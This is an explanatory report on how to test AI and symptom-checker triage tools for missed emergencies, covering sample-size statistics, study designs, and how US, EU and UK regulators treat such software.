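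In the first stage, a nurse would ring everyone in the tool-only group within minutes of the chat, because leaving patients alone with an unproven tool would be hard to justify. The app would give emergency instructions immediately and, before the nurse rang, ask all patients what they intended to do. The nurse would take a fresh history without seeing the tool's and correct the disposition if necessary. Once an independent committee was satisfied with the results, the nurses would ring only a random sample, since patients who expect a call may answer the tool less carefully.

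People would use their own phones and languages, parents and carers could answer for others, and the results would include anyone who could not start the chat.

For each missed emergency, clinicians would compare the transcript with the hospital record and the nurse's history, if there was one, to find where the interview failed. The remedy is better questioning if the tool never asked a question it needed to ask, a lower threshold for action if it named a heart attack but did not act on it, and plainer wording if the patient misunderstood the advice. For patients who could not start the chat at all, the remedy is probably a phone line that a person answers.

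## How much data a claim of safety needs

In the trial of unsupervised interviews, nurses would stop ringing every patient once an independent committee was satisfied with the results. Suppose the tool missed none of the first 26 emergencies. A tool that misses one emergency in ten would still do this about 6% of the time, so the committee would have reason to wait for data on more emergencies.

### When nobody has found a miss

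If a tool misses a share *m* of emergencies, and the emergencies are independent of each other, the chance that it misses none of *n* is (1 − *m*)^*n*. By convention, researchers rule out any value of *m* that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 emergencies, this is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons at a time when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

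In Zhou and Li's test of online messages, the four leading language models rated none of the 26 emergencies two or more levels too low, but their true rate of such severe under-triage could still be as high as 11%. Zhou and Li warn that a rate of zero doesn't guarantee safety, yet they report a confidence interval of 0% to 0%. They calculated it by repeatedly resampling their own cases, which included no severe misses, so none of the new samples could include one either. The same four models rated 35% to 58% of the emergencies one level too low, which the severe under-triage rate doesn't count.

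Google's AMIE completed 100 supervised chats without a safety stop, so the true stop rate could be as high as about 3%. This figure doesn't directly measure missed emergencies, because clinic staff had already screened out patients with emergencies. The researchers chose the number of patients mainly based on what the clinic could manage. A Canadian symptom checker caught all 10 emergencies in a waiting room, but it could still miss up to 26% of emergencies, the same share of seriously ill callers that 111 advisers missed.

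A tool must catch all of 59 emergencies to show that its miss rate is below 5%. But even a good tool, with a true miss rate of 1%, would miss at least one of the 59 about 45% of the time. A sensible plan therefore includes more patients and allows for a few misses.

| Misses found | Emergencies needed to show a rate below 5% | Emergencies needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
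| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Researchers have to choose a row of the table before they start, because if they can keep adding patients until the tool passes, it is more likely to pass by luck. If one contact in 100 is an emergency, they need about 30,000 contacts to collect 299 emergencies.

Meer and colleagues planned their Swiss trial to show that the symptom checker put fewer than 1% of patients in danger. Assuming a true rate of 0.5%, they calculated that they needed 2,185 patients for an 80% chance of success. The four cases that most of the final panel considered dangerous gave an upper bound of 0.36%. However, the limit was a share of all patients, so in a service where one contact in 100 is an emergency, a tool could miss every emergency and endanger only 1% of patients. In such a service, a rate of 0.36% would mean missing 36% of emergencies. The same problem affects the harm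 rate of 1.3–3.2% for telephone triage that *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage* uses as a comparison.

The bound also leaves out what was known about the risk before the study. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for combining that knowledge with the new data. For AI triage, prior knowledge would mostly justify more caution, because similar tools have missed many emergencies in earlier tests.

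### Why variants of one case are not new cases

The formula assumes independent emergencies, but ChatGPT Health's 64 emergency answers came from only four vignettes. Changing the patient's race or insurance produces another answer without producing another emergency. *GYROval*, a 2026 paper on testing language models, gives the standard correction, called the design effect. If each vignette has *k* variants, and *ρ* measures how alike the answers to one vignette are, then:

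effective number of cases = number of answers ÷ [1 + *ρ*(*k* − 1)]

If each vignette has 16 variants and all of them get the same answer (*ρ* = 1), 64 answers are equivalent to four independent cases. With *ρ* at 0.5, they are equivalent to fewer than eight. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that grouping related questions in a reading test for language models tripled the margin of error, equivalent to losing about nine-tenths of the sample.

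*Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025), a Swedish study, illustrates the problem in triage. Ilicki, Edman and colleagues wrote vignettes from real cases that a telephone advice line had triaged wrongly, and seven doctors entered them into a rule-based symptom checker. After exclusions, there were 390 results from 64 vignettes. The advice was urgent enough in 94% of the results (confidence interval 91% to 96%).

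All 25 failures came from four vignettes. Two of these gave the same medical information about children who were drinking or urinating a lot, which can be a sign of diabetes. The checker failed both every time because its designers had deliberately lowered the urgency for children with no other warning signs. The study therefore counted one design decision as 14 failures. If each vignette counts once, the checker failed on four of 64, or 6%, with a confidence interval of about 2% to 15%. The failure rate barely changes, but the upper limit rises from 9% to 15%.

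Repeating a case is worthwhile because it shows whether a language model answers consistently, but it can't show how the model would handle a different emergency.

### Showing that a tool is no worse than the present service

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three to compare two interventions can mislead. Suppose a tool missed none of 26 emergencies and a phone service missed 80 of 1,000. The upper bound on the miss rate is 11% for the tool and under 10% for the phone service, so comparing the bounds would favour the phone service merely because it has more data.

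The proper way to compare a new tool with the existing service is a non-inferiority study, which tests whether the tool is worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. The tool passes if the upper bound on the difference between the two miss rates is below that margin.

Let *p* be the miss rate expected of both and *d* the margin. Suppose the researchers accept a 5% chance of passing a tool that is worse by the full margin, and want an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as good as the service. Each group then needs about this many emergencies:

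*n* = 6.18 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

The two chances determine the figure of 6.18. Among the NHS 111 callers that Marincowitz and colleagues studied, *p* was 26%. With a margin of five percentage points, each group needs about 950 emergencies. About 3% of those callers became seriously ill, so the trial would need about 63,000 callers across both groups.

| Margin | Extra misses allowed per 1,000 emergencies | Emergencies per group | Callers in total |
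|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 points | up to 100 | 240 | 16,000 |
| 5 points | up to 50 | 950 | 63,000 |
| 2 points | up to 20 | 5,900 | 400,000 |

Somebody has to set the margin by judging how many extra missed emergencies the tool's benefits could justify, which statistics alone cannot settle. A region where many callers give up might accept five points because the tool would also reach people who now get no advice, but that reason doesn't apply in a region that answers the phone within a minute. Researchers will be tempted to choose a wide margin because it makes the trial affordable, so they should publish the second column of the table along with their choice.

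The effect of a margin also depends on how many seriously ill patients a service already misses. Ambulance call handlers in the related COVID-19 study missed 5% of the seriously ill, so a five-point margin would let a tool miss twice as many. But the handlers sent an ambulance to 83% of the callers who did not become seriously ill, so a trial also needs a margin for over-triage.

Researchers need fewer patients if the tool and an adviser assess the same people, because some emergencies will be easy for both and others hard for both. Miller recommends paired comparisons of language models for this reason. If their assessments differed in a fifth of emergencies, a comparison with a five-point margin would need about 500 emergencies in total instead of 1,900. However, this design compares only their advice, because each patient can follow only one of them.

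### Misses among patients sent home

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking anyone who reports no harm how thoroughly they looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. Triage studies are especially likely to miss harm because they didn't look thoroughly. Doctors examine the patients whom a tool sends to hospital, but often nobody checks on those it sends home. The missed emergencies are in the second group, so they go uncounted. This verification bias makes the tool look safer than it is.

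Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example from cancer screening in which most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but few of those with a normal scan do.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
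| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. If the other patients had cancer as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result, which is the assumption used in the last column, the scan caught only 67 of 117, or 57%. If "abnormal" meant "sent to hospital", a triage tool with the same results would appear to miss 9% of emergencies but would really miss 43%.

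This correction depends heavily on the five cancers found after a normal scan. If the biopsies had found only one, the corrected figure would be 87%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%. The same could easily happen with the hypothetical triage tool that misses half of all emergencies. About one in 200 of the patients it does not send to the emergency department has an emergency. If researchers followed up a random 200 of these patients, they would find no missed emergency more than a third of the time, and the corrected figure would then wrongly imply that the tool catches every emergency.

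Linking every contact to hospital and death records, as Marincowitz and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem. It also shows that a high rate of good outcomes among callers told to wait can be misleading. Of the callers whom 111 advised to look after themselves or wait, 98.7% neither died nor needed organ support within 30 days, yet the service missed 26% of the seriously ill. Serious illness was so rare that the figure would still have been 97% if 111 had told every caller to wait.

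### What counts as an emergency

Researchers who trace every patient still have to decide which of them had an emergency. Ilicki and colleagues mention a patient who reported a headache and later turned out to have an inflamed neck tendon and a heart attack. Judged by the final diagnosis, the advice to wait counts as a missed emergency. But doctors who saw only the reported symptoms might well have given the same advice, and the researchers excluded such cases as impossible to prevent.

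An expert panel can judge the advice by what the patient reported at the time, which is fair to the tool, but doctors disagree with each other. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician re-examine 15 disputed replies, the physician's preferred urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only six. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, recommend having two panels rate the cases independently and then settle their differences. Ilicki and colleagues instead used Sweden's national triage guideline, which is more consistent. However, the symptom checker's own rules come from that guideline, so the study mainly tested whether the software follows it. Any emergency that the guideline overlooks would not have counted as a miss.

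A later diagnosis can reveal a danger that the tool never asked about, but only if the patient sees a doctor again. It also doesn't show how ill the patient was at first contact. Pneumonia diagnosed eight weeks after a chat may have developed since.

Admissions and deaths are easier to collect for large numbers of people, but the choice between them changes the result. Of the 40,261 callers to 111, hospitals admitted 4,490 within 30 days, while 1,200 died or needed organ support. Admissions include people who were never in immediate danger, and may depend on how many beds are free. Death and organ support leave out many patients whom prompt treatment saved, so Martin's heart attack would not count as an emergency if he reached hospital in time and recovered without organ support.

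The best approach is probably to use records to find possible misses and then have doctors judge whether the right questions would have revealed the danger. A study could report the number of possible misses and the number in which doctors thought the right questions would have revealed the danger, so readers could see how much of the miss rate better questioning might prevent. The patient with the headache would count in the first total but perhaps not in the second.

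### Results for each condition and group

A tool's average error rate can hide a dangerously high rate in one group of patients. In the hospital records that Heerschap and colleagues studied, the more accurate of the two tools, a language model with a set of instructions, under-triaged 13% of all patients but 26% of those with acute neurological complaints, such as possible strokes. The other, rule-augmented tool under-triaged 58% of that group.

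A safety claim about strokes needs its own sample. If strokes make up 5% of emergencies and emergencies make up 1% of contacts, a study would need about 118,000 contacts to include 59 strokes. Researchers could find 59 strokes sooner by starting from hospital records and tracing what those patients had first told the service. This would measure how often the tool misses strokes, but not how many other people it sends to hospital needlessly.

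The same arithmetic applies to each group of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three separately by age and sex. Missing data can prevent this. Marincowitz and colleagues left ethnicity out of their analysis because it was unknown for 22% of callers, and for 34% of those who became seriously ill. A service that wants to know whether its tool is equally safe for all groups has to record such details from the start.

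### What each kind of study can support

Kopka and Feufel propose testing a tool first on vignettes, then with users, and finally in clinical trials. They suggest at least 45 vignettes, chosen to reflect the problems people bring. That number is reasonable for estimating overall accuracy, but if one contact in 100 is an emergency, a representative set of 45 would probably contain none. Even if 15 of the 45 were emergencies, as in the 2015 audit, a tool that caught all 15 could still miss up to 18% of emergencies overall.

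| Study | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One vignette, repeated many times | The tool answers this case consistently | How it handles other emergencies |
| Many different vignettes | Given the facts, the tool chooses suitable dispositions for cases like these | Whether it would obtain the facts |
| Simulated patients who withhold facts | The tool asks for what it needs | How real patients answer |
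| Volunteers acting out written cases | People can use the tool and understand its advice | What they do when they are ill |
| Past hospital records | The tool ranks very ill patients correctly | Whether it would send them in from home |
| Supervised use by real patients | The tool can interview patients like these while a clinician watches | Its miss rate, unless enough emergencies are included |
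| Tool and adviser assess the same patients, all followed up | The tool's advice misses no more emergencies than the adviser's, within the margin | What patients do when they have only the tool |
| Randomised trial, all patients followed up | Patients with emergencies reach care as reliably as they do now, within the margin | Rare conditions and later versions of the tool |
| Routine use, all patients followed up | This version has this miss rate in this service | Whether the old service would have done better |

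## What regulators require before use

No regulator in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom sets a maximum acceptable rate of missed emergencies for triage software. Each asks whether a product is a medical device and, if so, which risk class it belongs in. The class determines how much evidence the maker must produce and who reviews it. The answers depend heavily on what the maker says the product is for, so two apps that give a patient the same advice can face very different requirements.

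### When US law treats triage software as a device

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions from device law. Guidance from the FDA (2026) explains the four conditions for the exemption. The software must:

- not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG trace;
- work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines;
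- make its recommendations to a health professional;
- let that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

An app that advises Martin directly fails the third condition for the exemption. Under the guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The exemption is based on the assumption that the reader has the training to spot a mistake, which Martin lacks.

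Putting a clinician between the app and the patient may not restore the exemption. The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning and people rely more on automated suggestions when they are rushed. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, provided a clinician reviews the result, but it does intend to enforce them if the pain is acute and follows an injury. Software that advises whether to transfer a suspected stroke patient to a major stroke centre is also a device, even though it works from findings that clinicians have recorded. A tool that proposes dispositions for a nurse to approve would probably be a device too, since some of its patients have emergencies.

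Makers can sell some medical device software in the United States without showing the FDA any test results. The FDA publishes a list of software that it does not intend to regulate for now because it considers the risk low, and two entries could describe a symptom checker. One covers checklists of common symptoms that produce a list of possible conditions and advice on when to consult a professional. The other covers questionnaires that recommend the most appropriate type of healthcare facility.

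The limits of the exception are unclear. Under its policy on device software, the FDA oversees software that gives patients a diagnosis or treatment recommendation based on their own details. If an app tells Martin to go to an emergency department, its maker can argue that it has only recommended a type of facility, which the lenient list covers. If the app tells him that he has indigestion and should take an antacid, it has given a diagnosis and recommended a treatment, and the FDA would probably expect authorisation. A language model may well do both in one reply. The list describes checklists and questionnaires without specifying whether an open conversation counts as either.

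The evidence on symptom checkers gives little support for this leniency, since the median app in the 2020 audit missed more than 40% of emergencies. A tool that sends Martin to a pharmacist without mentioning indigestion does him the same harm.

Where the FDA does enforce the rules, its own staff review the evidence. Makers of class I devices must register them, label them properly and run a quality system. Makers of class II devices must also meet controls specific to the type of device and usually submit a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. The maker of a new kind of device with no equivalent can seek a lower class through the De Novo process. Nobody appears to have taken a language-model triage tool through any of these routes,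 so the class of such tools is unsettled.

### Consumer chatbots and "general wellness"

ChatGPT and its competitors answer questions about symptoms without FDA authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the agency's purview. Companies look to policies such as the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which covers low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) gives examples of acceptable claims, such as helping people lose weight, relax or manage stress. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* (2026) interprets this guidance and the guidance on clinical decision support, both updated in January, as an effort to relax the rules on wearables and other low-risk products.

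The wellness policy covers a chatbot that suggests a bedtime routine, but not one that tells a woman with a sudden headache to rest, because that chatbot is assessing a possible disease. Chatbot companies therefore also need to maintain that their products have no medical purpose, as OpenAI does when it says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Device law is based on intended use, and companies have considerable control over how they describe that use. As more people consult a chatbot about chest pain, the company's description becomes a less reliable guide to the risk.

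Some people outside the industry want the FDA to intervene. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are among the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

### The FDA's discussion paper

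In its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked the public 26 questions. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. It leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. Comments closed on 19 October.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices would place each function of a device on two axes. One runs from giving information to directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. In the paper's examples, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low risk and advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department is high risk, although both only give the user information. The most detailed account of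 the paper is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review.

The FDA would judge a conversation by where it could realistically lead, since a chat that begins with general information can end in an instruction. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive. Functions for patients might rank as riskier than the same functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise an error. Sending everyone to hospital would also count as a failure.

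The proposed testing is modelled on how medicine assesses doctors, with standard examinations followed by supervised practice. The examinations are benchmarks that would test the finished product as patients will use it, not just the underlying model. The paper lists ten areas for testing, and half of them closely match ways triage goes wrong.

| Area | What the tests would look for | A triage failure they could catch |
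|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Slow escalation as a case develops; too much reassurance | Telling a patient with a worsening asthma attack to wait a day or two |
| Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions; settling on an answer too early | Never asking how quickly a headache came on |
| Knowing its limits | False confidence | Calling jaw pain on the stairs a dental problem |
| Consistency | Different answers when the wording or order changes | Sending only one of two people with the same brain bleed to hospital |
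| Subgroups | Worse results for some dialects, accents or levels of literacy | Missing an emergency that a patient describes in a second language |

The judges should be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. The FDA would allow another language model to act as judge if it met the same standard. That could make large tests affordable, but a model judge can distort the results. In the experiments by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, two models scored conditional advice as a missed emergency even though following it would have taken the patient to hospital.

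Next would come what the paper calls clinical confirmation. It describes five methods, in increasing order of rigour and of exposure for patients:

1. The maker runs the device on information from past patients.
2. The device runs alongside normal care, with its outputs recorded but hidden. The FDA calls this shadow deployment.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases.
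5. A prospective study follows real patients, sometimes in a randomised trial.

According to the paper, a device "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". For triage, the early methods leave much untested. Records of past patients contain only the questions asked at the time, so they cannot show whether the device would have asked better ones. Shadow deployment works well for software that reads X-rays, which can run unnoticed, but a triage tool has to interview the patient, and its questions may change what the patient then tells the nurse. Actors can test the questioning, but they know their symptoms and aren't frightened. For a tool that will advise patients without a clinician, only the fifth method on the list could show whether people with emergencies reach care.

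Where no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. These standards are very different because a panel has time to discuss each case, whereas a typical clinician may miss many emergencies, as the Californian emergency nurses did. A triage app usually replaces someone else, such as a call adviser or a patient deciding alone.

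The FDA also concedes that such studies may be too small to test effectiveness in the traditional way, and asks how large they should be. If one contact in 100 is an emergency, a study of 300 patients would include about three emergencies, and a tool that caught all three could still miss up to 63% of emergencies in wider use.

### Objections to the paper

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, clinicians and device companies all sent comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the paper gives no consistent way to place a device on either axis. Two companies could describe the same product differently, and small differences in wording could greatly change the cost. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples that count the harm of both missed and needless referrals. That would especially help with triage, because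 someone would have to state how many needless trips are acceptable to avoid one missed heart attack.

The Chamber also opposes treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that prepares someone for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The distinction is sound, but it does little to help makers of triage tools, because when Martin asks at nine in the evening whether to call an ambulance, he decides before any clinician can check the answer.

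The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which might suggest that a device has general, human-like ability. It would rather devices were tested on specific tasks, such as gathering information and recognising when to escalate. This seems right for triage, because a high mark for medical knowledge could hide poor judgement about urgency, as it would have for the models in the British experiment.

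Device lawyers and consultants found the FDA's discussion paper incomplete. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do. The FDA's paper does not explain how a maker should derive pass marks for a device whose outputs vary, which Lenz thinks should come before any discussion of testing methods. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not specify which functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to device classes I to III. A company could therefore place its triage tool in the highest-risk part of the grid and still not know whether it needed a trial.

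The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. People who want proof first and those who favour early use disagree about this. Innolitics strongly supports the exchange, arguing that a premarket study captures one version of a product in one population, months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics' clients would benefit from cheaper submissions, but its point about versions is fair.

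For monitoring, the paper mentions repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for changes in performance. Repeating a benchmark would show whether an update had made the tool worse on the test cases, but not what happened to patients the tool had sent home. Lenz adds that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after approval to settle some questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option.

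Binding rules may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but important guidance followed only years later. In the meantime, individual regulatory decisions set the precedents.

### What the clearance of a diabetes chatbot rested on

In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. According to the law firm Steptoe, its maker describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". Patients report their blood sugar by voice or text, and a fixed algorithm then calculates the dose from a plan set by their clinician.

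The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* puts UpDoc in class II and finds it equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin app. It doesn't mention a language model, and its entry under "Clinical Studies" is "Not applicable". The FDA instead based its clearance on studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app without dangerous errors, documents about how the company had designed and tested the software, and a plan that allows future changes, such as adding languages or new ways to enter data, as long as the dosing logic stays fixed.

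After the August paper came out, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. The agency may exclude UpDoc from that category because its language model only handles the conversation, though this explanation appears in neither the spokesperson's statement nor the summary.

A triage company could try the same design, with a language model talking to patients and fixed rules choosing the disposition, but the safety argument would be weaker. UpDoc's algorithm needs a blood sugar reading, which the patient can check on a meter, whereas triage rules need facts that come out only if the conversation goes well. If the model records Martin's "tightness" as indigestion, the rules will send him to the wrong place every time, and testing the rules alone would not reveal the error. The FDA would need evidence about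 the interview as well as the rules, and UpDoc's clearance gives little indication of how much.

### Use before authorisation

The FDA lets a few companies offer devices to patients without premarket authorisation through a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). Companies may ask the FDA not to enforce this requirement and certain others while they collect and share data on how their devices perform. The devices must serve patients in a Medicare programme for chronic conditions. The FDA announced the first participant, the glucose-sensor company Dexcom, in July. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices work for their intended uses.

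Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* names three more participants. Cadence uses an algorithm to adjust blood pressure medicines, SonderMind offers a mental health app, and Limbic provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent. None of them decides whether a patient with new symptoms needs an ambulance.

A triage tool would be unlikely to qualify for the FDA's TEMPO pilot. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reports in *Staying on TEMPO* that the FDA expects to admit up to about ten manufacturers in each clinical area and will screen out devices that could pose a serious risk. The pilot is therefore a precedent for early use under monitoring, but only where mistakes usually leave time for correction. A patient whose blood pressure rises over several weeks will probably have another reading, whereas a missed bleed around the brain may be fatal before anyone can correct the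 mistake. ArentFox Schiff also notes that the FDA has not specified how much evidence a company needs to be admitted.

States can run their own experiments. A 2024 Utah law created an office that can relax state rules for companies testing AI. In January 2026, the state announced that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew some prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. Under the plan, doctors would first review 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Even if they found no serious mistakes in a class, the true rate of serious mistakes in that class could be as high as 1.2%.

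Renewing a prescription is also much narrower than triage, because a doctor has already chosen the medicine and the patient has already taken it. Utah reviews every early decision and then fewer later ones, much like the staged trial in which nurses would ring every patient at first. For triage, though, the reviewers would need to speak to patients and check what happened to them. A state can suspend its own rules about who may practise medicine, but it cannot waive federal device law.

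### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. Rule 11 of the regulation puts software in class IIa or higher if people use its information to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The software goes into class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and into class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

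Read literally, Rule 11 would put nearly every tool that can send home a patient having a heart attack in class III. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group is less strict because it also takes into account how much the information influences care. It draws on an international scheme that describes triage as driving clinical management, one step below diagnosing or treating. Under this guidance, triage for critical conditions belongs in class IIb.

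For class IIa and above, the maker's evidence must be checked by a notified body, an independent organisation, usually private, that a national authority has designated and the maker pays. The maker must submit a clinical evaluation, which for software should show that the output relates to the patient's condition, that the software processes its inputs correctly, and that it achieves the intended result in the people who will use it. Class III normally requires a clinical investigation. For the lower classes, makers can often rely on existing data, and the regulation sets no minimum number of emergencies that the evidence must include. Notified bodies have not yet checked some older symptom checkers, because products that their makers had certified themselves as class I under the previous rules can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if they meet certain conditions and do not change significantly.

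The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. Its list of high-risk uses includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". This clearly covers software that ranks patients in an emergency department, but it may not cover a GP's app that only occasionally has to recognise an emergency. Such an app would probably count as high-risk anyway, because the Act also covers AI in medical devices that need a notified body's approval.

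Providers of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and state its accuracy in the instructions. The Act largely leaves open which accuracy measure to use, so a provider could report overall accuracy, which can be high even when the system misses emergencies.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Buyers who want to rely on the Act's protections need to check which dates apply to the product. In December 2025 the Commission proposed softening Rule 11 and removing medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements, which would leave these devices regulated mainly by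 device law.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still bases its device law on the older EU rules, while Northern Ireland follows the current ones. Under older guidance from the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), symptom checkers that do more than signpost people to care are mostly in class I, so their makers declare compliance themselves and register the product with the MHRA. An approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, must assess class IIa tools, which allow direct diagnosis.

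The same app could therefore need an outside assessor in Dublin but not in London. Its maker would still have to prepare a clinical evaluation for class I, but no independent expert would have to read it before patients used the app. In 2022 the UK government said it intended to move more software into higher classes, in line with the international scheme.

The MHRA's view of chatbots is similar to the FDA's. It said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model was unlikely to be a medical device if its developer made no medical claims, but that one adapted for a medical purpose probably would be. The maker of an NHS triage tool built on a language model would struggle to argue that the tool is general-purpose, but could more plausibly argue that it only directs patients to services.

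Two initiatives may change the rules. In 2024 the MHRA opened the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators work on problems in testing particular AI devices, such as made-up statements and performance that changes over time. Taking part does not authorise a product. In 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. The commission could close the most obvious gap by recommending independent assessment for software that routes patients with new symptoms, whether or not it names a diagnosis.

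### How the three systems compare

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a triage app a device? | Yes if it advises patients, but the FDA does not enforce the rules for some symptom questionnaires | Yes if its maker intends a medical purpose | Often, but older guidance left out most tools that only signpost |
| Likely class | Unsettled for language models | IIa or higher; IIb for critical conditions under EU guidance | I, or IIa if it allows direct diagnosis |
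| Main evidence | Class II: usually equivalence to an existing device. Class III: premarket approval | Clinical evaluation; class III normally needs a clinical investigation | Clinical evaluation |
| Who checks it before use | The FDA, where it enforces the rules | A notified body | The maker for class I; an approved body for class IIa |
| Rules specific to AI | Discussion paper only | AI Act duties for high-risk systems | None of its own; the national commission advises |
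| Maximum missed-emergency rate | None | None | None |

The EU has stricter written requirements than the US or Britain, and is the only one of the three where outside review of a new triage tool is normally expected. The evidence may still not be made public, because the EU requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance for class III and implantable devices, but not for software in class IIa or IIb. No patient-facing language-model tool for triaging new symptoms appears to have FDA authorisation. In Europe and Britain, a product could be approved without any public record of how many emergencies it detected in testing.

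American and British rules treat telling patients where to go for care as less risky than telling them what they have. This gives companies a reason to hide the diagnosis and show only the advice on where to go, although that advice sends a patient to hospital or keeps them at home. Regulators could remove that incentive by classifying triage tools according to the most urgent condition their users might have.

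Until the rules improve, a health service buying a tool cannot treat a certificate or registration number as proof that the tool finds emergencies. It can ask the supplier how many independent emergencies the tool was tested on, how many it missed and which version was tested. If the supplier responds with a 510(k) summary marked "Not applicable" under clinical studies, the service will have to find out for itself how many emergencies the tool misses.

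## Whether monitoring can find missed emergencies

Early use is defensible only if a health service finds missed emergencies soon enough to act on them. Services rely heavily on voluntary reports, which depend on somebody noticing that something went wrong. When software advises a patient to stay at home, there may be nobody to notice. If the patient gets worse, the ambulance crew and the hospital may never learn that the patient had used an app first.

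### Why voluntary reports fall short

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) spent about a year investigating the online forms patients use to contact their GP. Its July 2024 report, *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, concludes that the forms contributed to some incidents and that staff did not always report them. National records of serious incidents contained only a few that mentioned remote care, but staff at the practices HSSIB visited gave examples of actual or potential harm, and patients described harm to relatives.

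One case did reach the national records. A patient with a history of skin cancer reported a skin problem online, and a GP made a non-urgent referral. When the problem got worse, the patient sent a second form, which did not mention the earlier cancer. Administrative staff assumed a specialist was already following the patient and marked the request as routine. Two weeks later a GP suspected a more aggressive cancer, and the patient needed complex surgery. The local investigator listed the form's questions and the way the tool showed the patient's history among the contributing causes. Without that investigation, the case might have looked like a cancer that simply grew while the patient waited.

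HSSIB also found that the tools did not always collect what clinicians needed. Patients who write freely may leave out important facts, while fixed questions may cover only one problem. Patients prefer fewer questions, but clinicians want more detail. Some GPs said patients gave inaccurate answers to get the outcome they wanted. Missing or inaccurate information makes errors harder to find later, because a reviewer may see nothing alarming on a seriously ill patient's form.

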